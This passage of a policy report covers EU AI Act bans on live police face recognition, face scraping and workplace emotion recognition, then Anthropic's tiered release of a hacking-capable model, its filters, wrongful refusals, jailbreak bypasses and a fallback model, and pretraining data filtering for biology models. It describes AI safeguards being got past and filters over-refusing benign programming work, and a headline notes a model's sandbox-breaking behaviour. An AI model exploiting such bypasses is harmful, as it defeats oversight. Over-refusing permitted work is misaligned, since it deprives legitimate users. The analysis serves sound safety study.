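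The European regulation makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason to handle the material. Its preamble says this includes red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. Because the defence has to exist in national law, a company that tests in several countries must check the law in each. Developers can do some safety work without generating anything, such as removing abuse images from training data, but this does not show what the finished system will produce.

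In Britain, the defences in section 72 would not clearly protect a company's own testers. The factsheet describes a separate "technology testing defence", under which a minister may permit selected organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. Restricting the defence to selected organisations is sensible, because an offender could otherwise claim to be a researcher, but it makes outside testing depend on the minister permitting enough of them. Permission to possess a generator is also not enough, because testers need legal protection for any images it produces.

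## Biometric identification and bans tied to place, person and timing

The European Union added the ban on nudifiers to the prohibitions it had adopted in 2024 in Article 5 of the AI Act. Several of the original bans leave a technology legal in general and forbid it only in certain places, on certain people or at a certain speed. Three of them concern biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or gait.

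These bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) use many examples to explain how the Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

| Banned | Nearest legal variant | What the line rests on |
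|---|---|---|
| Police identifying people from live cameras in public places, with three exceptions | The same search on a recording | Timing, along with place and user |
| Building a face-recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Collecting images of one suspect or a defined group | Discrimination |
| Inferring the emotions of workers or students from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring customers' emotions | Target class |
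| Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so as to distort behaviour and cause significant harm | A product for the same people that does not cause such harm | Target class and effect |

### Live identification by the police

Remote biometric identification means comparing people's biometric data with a reference database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The ban on real-time use applies to the police and anyone acting on their behalf. It covers physical places open to the public, including stations, shops and stadiums, but not border checkpoints, prisons or websites. Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024), a group of European Parliament members, asked the Commission to clarify where public space ends, for example around schools.

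Police may use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 categories of crime, from murder to environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

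A member state must first pass a law that allows some or all of these uses. Each use then needs its own authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit the search to a particular area, period and target.

The guidelines give the example of police at a festival who compare everyone entering with a list of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission considers this illegal, because the police are merely hoping that someone on the list will turn up. If they have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to believe that he will attend, the search may be lawful.

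### Where a short delay stops counting

A police force might try to avoid the ban by storing each image for a minute before searching it. The Act's definition of real-time identification therefore includes "limited short delays", as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The European Commission's *Recital 17* also rules out using "minor delays" to avoid the ban. Neither text specifies the length of these delays in minutes.

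Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay counts as significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. How long that takes depends on the location. Twenty minutes may be long enough at a station where trains leave every five minutes, but not at a concert where the audience stays for three hours.

This test is hard to apply at a train station. If police identify a passenger 20 minutes after he boards a train, they can still meet him when he gets off. The guidelines also describe real-time systems as tools for reacting quickly and tracking people's movements, which suggests that a court should treat this as real-time use. But a police lawyer could argue that it isn't, because the passenger had already left the station when he was identified.

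### One program, three uses

Suppose police have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking and expect him to pass through the main station on Friday. Their software turns a face into a mathematical description, called a template, and compares it with stored templates.

If police run the software on Friday's live cameras, they need a national law, an authorisation and the other safeguards. In a country without such a law, the search is illegal. If they want the man for burglary instead, the live search is illegal everywhere in the EU, because burglary is not one of the listed crimes. Under the guidelines, this is so even if the police have a description of a particular burglar and limit the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend.

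If the police instead search last week's footage, the ban does not apply, even for the burglary. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out weaker conditions for later identification. The police must request authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Each search must be linked to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based only on a match.

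Those conditions are not yet in force. The guidelines gave August 2026 as the expected start date, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027. Until then, the limits on searching recordings come mainly from data protection law and national law.

The third use is unlocking a phone. The phone checks whether the face in front of it matches its owner's stored template. The owner takes part knowingly, and the phone does not search a database of other people. The Act calls this verification and leaves it outside the ban because it is likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights.

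### Wrong matches

Article 5 does not set a maximum error rate, but police must describe their system's accuracy in the rights assessment. According to the guidelines, error rates may differ by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. Live use makes errors more dangerous because officers have little time to check a match before acting on it.

The number of errors also depends on how many comparisons the software makes, which is the number of faces it scans multiplied by the number on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Real rates vary with the lighting, the camera and the people compared.

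| Search | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries to unlock a phone | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 50,000 passengers against one suspect | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 passengers against a list of 1,000 | 50 million | 50 |
| One face from a recording against 600,000 stored faces | 600,000 | 0.6 |

At this rate, police searching for one suspect would probably stop nobody by mistake, but police with a list of 1,000 might stop 50 innocent passengers in a day. The requirement to target a specific person therefore reduces errors as well as surveillance. Waiting does not make a match more accurate. In the last row, the chance of at least one false match is still about 45 per cent if the person in the recording is not in the database.

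Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, and an innocent person became the target of a criminal investigation. This account comes from *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed the complaint. The authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. An innocent person can become a target through a false match, or because the software correctly identifies a protester who has done nothing wrong.

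### Collecting faces

The scraping ban applies to AI tools that create or enlarge a face-recognition database by automatically and indiscriminately collecting face images from websites or other sources. The Commission compares this untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner. A tool that searches only for images of one criminal, or of a defined group of trafficking victims, remains legal. Weapons law similarly bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

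If someone tries to evade the ban by scraping one group at a time, the guidelines treat the scraping as untargeted when the end result is functionally the same as scraping everyone at once. But a company may scrape millions of faces to train a generator of fictitious people, because that system does not identify anyone. The ban therefore depends partly on the purpose of the scraping, as well as on whether it is targeted.

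Face databases that companies scraped before February 2025 also fall outside the ban, provided nobody enlarges them through more untargeted scraping. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, requires its members to destroy their existing stocks of mines. Data protection law partly fills the gap for older databases, since the Commission sees no lawful basis in it for untargeted scraping of faces.

### Emotions at work and weaknesses due to age

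Under the EU AI Act, a call centre may use voice software to detect anger in a customer, but not in the employee on the same call. The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, including recruitment and admissions, because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. The Act's preamble also cites doubts about whether AI can infer emotions reliably, but those doubts apply equally to customers, so they cannot explain why the ban protects only the employee.

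The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop may not monitor its staff's emotions to prevent theft. A system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues may qualify, but general monitoring for stress or burnout does not. An employer may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, for example among people handling hazardous chemicals. Detecting a driver's fatigue needs no exception, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

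The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training if managers never see the results and it has no effect on the employee's job. Article 5 contains no such exception, so an employer who relies on this reading takes some legal risk.

The ban on exploiting vulnerable people protects children, older people, people with disabilities and people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It covers, for example, an AI toy that offers a child digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, but would normally allow one that rewards reading. Mine law also depends on the type of target, but it bans any mine built for a person to set off. The AI rule lets companies build products for children and forbids only harmful exploitation.

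A product can break this rule through either its "objective" or its "effect". The toymaker therefore cannot avoid the ban by proving that nobody meant to endanger children, whereas the maker of a laser rangefinder can avoid the laser ban by showing that the device was not designed to blind. The drawback is uncertainty about which harms are "significant" and how likely they have to be.

### National authorisations and enforcement

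For countries that pass the necessary laws, Article 5 has become a licensing system for live identification. Italy has begun to use real-time facial recognition, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (1 October 2026). Italian politicians had been arguing about the technology in July (Euronews, *KI-Gesetz der EU*, 2026), and the EU's rights agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance. In Sweden, police in Malmö were due to have a real-time system in use by the autumn, according to Gräsberg's *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2026).

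Under the guidelines, market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the bans, but many states were slow to appoint them. The Austrian ruling came from a data protection authority instead, and it concerned a search of an existing photograph, which Article 5 does not ban.

### Too many exceptions, or too few

The European Parliament supported a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023, then accepted exceptions in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, asks whether the result is "much ado about nothing". The question is reasonable because the exceptions cover a long list of crimes, a "foreseeable" terrorist threat could last for months, and the Act does not apply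 to systems used exclusively for national security.

A listed crime justifies a search only if a judge or independent authority also finds the search necessary. In one of the Commission's examples, police at a football stadium use a watch list that mixes serious criminals with burglars and vulnerable people. This use is illegal even though some people on the list would qualify. But outsiders will find it hard to check whether judges are as strict as the Commission, because police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database and the annual reports leave out sensitive operational details.

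Supporters of police use object that the ban protects criminals. The British government, which the AI Act does not bind, claims in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the technology helps police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". It promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog instead of a ban. Civil liberties groups call live use "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. "Indiscriminate" describes the data collection better than the matching, since a camera has to scan every passer-by even when police want only one person.

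The Home Office's claim covers facial recognition in general, so it does not show how many arrests required live cameras. EU police can still search recordings, so the ban prevents only the additional arrests they would have made by identifying people in real time. It does prevent some, such as the arrest of a burglar whom police could have sought in one neighbourhood over one weekend. Legislators could add burglary to the list without changing the rule's structure, but each added crime would expose more passers-by to scanning.

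The rule also treats police more strictly than shops. A shopping centre that uses live face recognition to look for shoplifters on its own behalf does not breach Article 5, but it does if it acts for the police. Data protection law often prohibits the private use as well. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, stopped a supermarket from using the technology against shoplifters. One reason to treat the police differently is that they can detain the people they identify.

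### The ability stays available

The real-time ban applies only to use. A company may still make and sell the software, subject to the rules for high-risk systems, and a police force may install cameras capable of face recognition. The guidelines discuss a city that puts such cameras outside places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with gay people. Installing them is legal under the Act, and the breach begins when someone uses them to identify passers-by indiscriminately. An inspector would learn little from the cameras without records of the searches.

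The other three bans also apply to suppliers, but a supplier may not know where a customer will use a general-purpose system. The Commission accepts that the developer of a system that can infer emotions may have to rely mainly on contract terms that forbid customers from using it on workers and students. The developer should also act if it learns of misuse, which is easier when customers use the system on the developer's platform.

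This approach is common. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. They found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". The EU's rule on live identification is a partial exception, because police need permission before they search. But this safeguard depends on the users being public bodies that must ask a judge and keep records. A stalker running face-matching software at home does neither, and the real-time ban does not cover him because it applies only to law enforcement.

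## Hacking ability in one model offered under two sets of safeguards

The EU makes police ask permission before they search live cameras for a face, and some AI developers now run their own permission schemes for hacking capabilities. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply to Anthropic for approval to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

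Fable's filters block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Blocked hacking questions go instead to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology questions to Opus 5, both weaker models than Fable.

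### From a closed list to an application form

Anthropic began with a much simpler restriction. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which received the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

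Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the project a "differential access program", in which some users get an ability before others or instead of them.

A week later Anthropic offered its next model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two differ in their safeguards and have different names for that reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says it had since improved them. It also had a commercial reason to sell its best model widely, so outside tests of the safeguards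 matter more than the company's own assurance.

In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three tiers of access. The original partners moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted researchers and partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Mythos with an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber. Each company chooses its own customers, so an applicant rejected by one can try the other.

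### Why repair and attack need the same skill

Suppose a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data fits. Any excess overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. To find this flaw, attackers and defenders both have to read the code, work out which data can reach the copying step and notice that the check is missing. The defender then adds the check, while the attacker prepares data that overflows the space and changes what the program does.

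Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. A rule that permitted the first and forbade the second would also restrict defenders, who use both. A model that can build a working exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies, found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, and this helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

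Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

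A ban on exploit writing alone would therefore have removed the ability in which Mythos Preview was most clearly ahead, while leaving most of the searching for flaws legal. That is a fair argument for such a ban, although defenders could no longer use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. The advantage in discovery also seems to have grown since. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's own test, and Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that it roughly doubled the previous version's results on Firefox.

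Defenders also race attackers once a flaw is known, because the same information helps defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. In October 2026 developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

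### Two older attempts to split hacking tools

Governments tried to separate criminal hacking tools from defensive ones long before AI could write exploits. The Council of Europe opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. Article 6 requires parties to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to use it for such a crime. The article excludes work such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

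The convention's explanatory report describes an argument much like the one over blinding lasers. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use. They compromised on tools designed "primarily" for crime, and expected this to exclude most tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

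Article 6 would not normally apply to Mythos, because Anthropic did not design it mainly for crime. It could apply to someone who retrains a general model for break-ins and sells the result to thieves, since that person has "adapted" it. Article 6 requires criminal intent, which protects honest developers well but also means it does not cover a developer who carelessly gives everyone a powerful hacking model.

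The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 states coordinate their export controls, tried defining a control by function. In 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or direct such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

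Defenders objected to the control on technology because a good bug report explains how to exploit the flaw. The US Commerce Department's 2015 draft rule might have required researchers to get an export licence before sending such a report to a software company abroad. The department shelved the draft and sought changes. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

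After that revision, export controls could apply to an explanation of a flaw sold to a spyware company but not to the same explanation in a bug report. This is workable when an official can see who sent the document, who received it and why. But a hosted model receives millions of requests from strangers, any of whom can claim to be fixing a bug.

### Who is asking, and for what

Anthropic handles that problem by checking the user, the request or both. Version 5.2 is available in three main ways:

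| Route | Who can use it | What limits hacking help |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Strict filters; a weaker model answers blocked requests |
| Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program | Approved security teams | Looser filters, with three tiers of access |
| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security | Business customers, even without that approval | The product's functions: scanning code, monitoring changes to it and tracking repairs |

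The third route limits what customers can do with the model and depends less on who they are. It resembles sealing a dangerous component inside a tool, although all three routes use the same weights.

Checking users means using identity as a proxy for intention. This is reasonable, because a bank's security team has a lawful job to do and a reputation to lose. It fails when a thief steals the team's password or an employee misuses the account, because the requests still come from an approved customer. Checking also excludes defenders who lack time to apply. Anthropic lets volunteers who maintain open-source software apply through a separate programme, but they still have to know about it and qualify.

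Smaller AI systems, which Anthropic calls classifiers, read the exchange and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they sort requests into three groups: benign ones, such as ordinary programming; ambiguous ones, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, which a defender or an attacker might request; and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Fable 5's classifiers blocked both the ambiguous and the harmful requests.

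The safeguards also blocked some requests that were probably benign. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It expects that a trick for evading the filter will usually get only slightly past it, and with a large margin will reach only something harmless. The larger margin also means that some programmers with ordinary bugs get the weaker model.

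### Misses and wrongful refusals

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful request, or it can block a harmless one. Anthropic has published several figures that bear on these mistakes:

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 5% of sessions | Sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards intervened, rightly or wrongly |
| Zero harmful requests answered | One outside partner's test of Fable 5 with single requests, some using 30 publicly known tricks |
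| Over 99% blocked | Attempts to use one reported bypass, after Anthropic retrained the filter against it |
| 5.1 points lost | Fable 5.1's score on a programming test, compared with Mythos 5.1's |
| 55% fewer blocks | Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 in early use (about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

The lost points are the clearest sign of wrongful refusals. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, traces them to cyber safeguards that intervened in tasks involving no hacking. The 5 per cent figure is less informative because it combines correct blocks with mistaken ones. It also counts sessions across all users, most of whom never raise the subject, so a security engineer may trigger the filter many times a day.

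None of these figures measures how often the safeguards miss harmful requests in real use. The second comes closest, but it covers only single requests, and an attacker can spread a task over a long conversation. The third covers only a trick that Anthropic already knew about. A fall in blocks is also ambiguous, because the filter may be wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests or missing more harmful ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

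Here is a hypothetical example with invented rates. A service receives a billion requests, of which a million are harmful. Its operator can choose between two settings of the filter:

| Hypothetical setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 0.1%, wrongly blocks 1% | 1,000 | 9.99 million |
| Misses 0.01%, wrongly blocks 3% | 100 | 29.97 million |

At the first setting, ten of every 11 blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter is right at least 99 per cent of the time about both harmful and harmless requests. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so a small error rate among them produces most of the blocks. The stricter setting blocks another 900 harmful requests and another 20 million harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do with the 900 answers.

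A low miss rate also gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts. An operator that closed the account after ten attempts would cut that chance to about 1 per cent, unless the attacker opened new accounts. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic to its most capable models partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

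Misses are not independent, however, because a single trick can work on every forbidden request. If an attack needed five forbidden answers and misses were independent at 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting all five at the first attempt would be one in a thousand million million. A trick that worked on every request would supply all five. Developers call this a universal jailbreak, and it is the failure they fear most. An outside bug bounty found none for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

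The weaker model that answers blocked requests also poses a risk. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback model. This limits the damage but does not remove it, since in a June test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 per cent of runs, compared with 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5.

### What a failed test leaves open

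Fable and Mythos illustrate why a capability evaluation cannot certify that a model lacks an ability. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, did well on such tasks. An inspector who tested Fable only through its public interface might have concluded that it could not hack.

An inspector could ask for the filters to be switched off, but a model's failure to complete an attack would still prove little. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, as Epoch AI notes. Ten failures do not show that the other models were incapable of the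 attack. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would probably fail all ten, yet an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

The result also depends on the simulation the testers build. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Real networks have staff who notice an intrusion and respond, so a model may look more dangerous in a simulation without them than it is. Attackers also develop better tools after the test, which may make the model more dangerous than it looked. Testers of the M85 bomblet faced a similar gap between the range and the field, but a model, unlike a bomblet, can gain new abilities when someone gives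 it better instructions.

Versions of a model that share a name can differ in hacking ability. Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much better. A certificate for the early version would have been wrong about the one Anthropic supplied.

### Eighteen days under export control

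The US government imposed the strictest public restriction of 2026 on hacking-capable models ten days after President Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing of new models, according to the order.

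On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

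Nationality is a poor guide to a person's skill or intentions. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. The argument is strong because every known filter sometimes fails, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government's letter did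 not detail its concern, and after three days officials had little basis for knowing whether the failure was narrow.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported method. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic then proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Under the first criterion, the same failure is scored as less serious as weaker models improve, because Fable's answer adds less to what is already available.

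Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Secrecy can help keep developers from training a model to do well or badly on the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the threshold lies.

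### How quickly the ability spreads

A restriction on the strongest model is less useful once cheaper models catch up. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by August researchers were increasingly worried about mid-priced models, which had become much better at hacking.

Anthropic's own scores follow the same pattern. Mythos 5.1, a restricted model released on 1 September, succeeded in 61.7 per cent of runs in a simulated-attack test and rediscovered 78.3 per cent of a set of published flaws. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work and had released by early October, scored 67.6 and 81.3 per cent on the same measures. Within about five weeks, Anthropic's mainstream model had an ability that the company had reserved for approved organisations, and only safeguards kept ordinary customers from using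 it.

Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". On that view, restricted access gives defenders only a head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they repair before the abilities spread. Partners had reported finding 10,000 serious flaws by June, but many still needed someone to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it.

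## Biology models and weights that cannot be recalled

The filters that separate Fable from Mythos work because Anthropic's customers never hold the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, since anyone who downloads the model can strip them out. Some developers of biology models have therefore tried to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights by removing the relevant material from the training data. If this worked completely, the permitted model would lack the ability itself, much as a vehicle mine lacks a tripwire.

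### A genome model that never saw human viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built the DNA model Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. Evo 2 learned patterns in the four chemical letters of DNA, much as a language model learns which words tend to follow which. It trained on 9.3 trillion of those letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). It can design new stretches of DNA and predict which mutations are harmful, and its predictions for one breast cancer gene were over 90 per cent accurate.

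The developers published the weights, code and training data. Before training, they removed viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from the data. They kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They therefore drew the line by target class, meaning what each virus infects.

ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 does poorly on the excluded viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. When researchers asked it for the sequences of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. However, a specialised version of the same model designed 285 phages, 16 of which replicated and suppressed the target bacteria but not unrelated strains.

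Most of those tests are the developers' own. The exclusion also takes a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, as a ban on writing exploits would. A model that cannot predict how a mutation changes a human virus is less useful to a health agency tracking a new variant. ESM3, a model of proteins rather than DNA, also did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*).

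### Language models that never read the dangerous text

Leaving a subject out of a language model is harder, because the model learns from text about almost everything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to leave out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

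A program first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strict filter removed all flagged documents, 8.42 per cent of those in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A looser version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small AI classifier, which assessed their meaning and rejected only 4.96 per cent of all documents in that stage. The classifier therefore passed nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged there as harmless. The word list is easy to apply, but it is far too broad a proxy for harmful content. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

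The researchers measured the gap with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on this set, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

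The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives in the study. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid a safeguard added after training. This matters because honest users often adapt a downloaded model to their own work and could remove a weaker safeguard without knowing it.

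O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens used in those steps amount to less than a thousandth of each model's original training data. Omitting data from pretraining is the most durable safeguard so far for published weights, but further training can restore the missing ability, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

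Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the missing facts came with the question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. They could still use facts supplied to them, and a model with web search can look facts up. The researchers reply that anyone with the same search tool could find those facts without the model. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can also explain what it finds to someone who would not have understood it. A safeguard added after training worked better in these tests, so the researchers recommend using both, although no combination withstood every attack they tried.

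This weakness could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train the model without the hazardous facts, keep those facts in a separate database, and connect the database only for approved users. The dangerous component could then be detached, which is not normally possible with a general-purpose model.

The experiment was small by current standards, and the models were weaker than others of their size. Filtering out toxic text has also not given durable protection against toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering would do little to limit a model's hacking ability, because a model that learns to program from ordinary code has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in software.

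### Checking that something is missing

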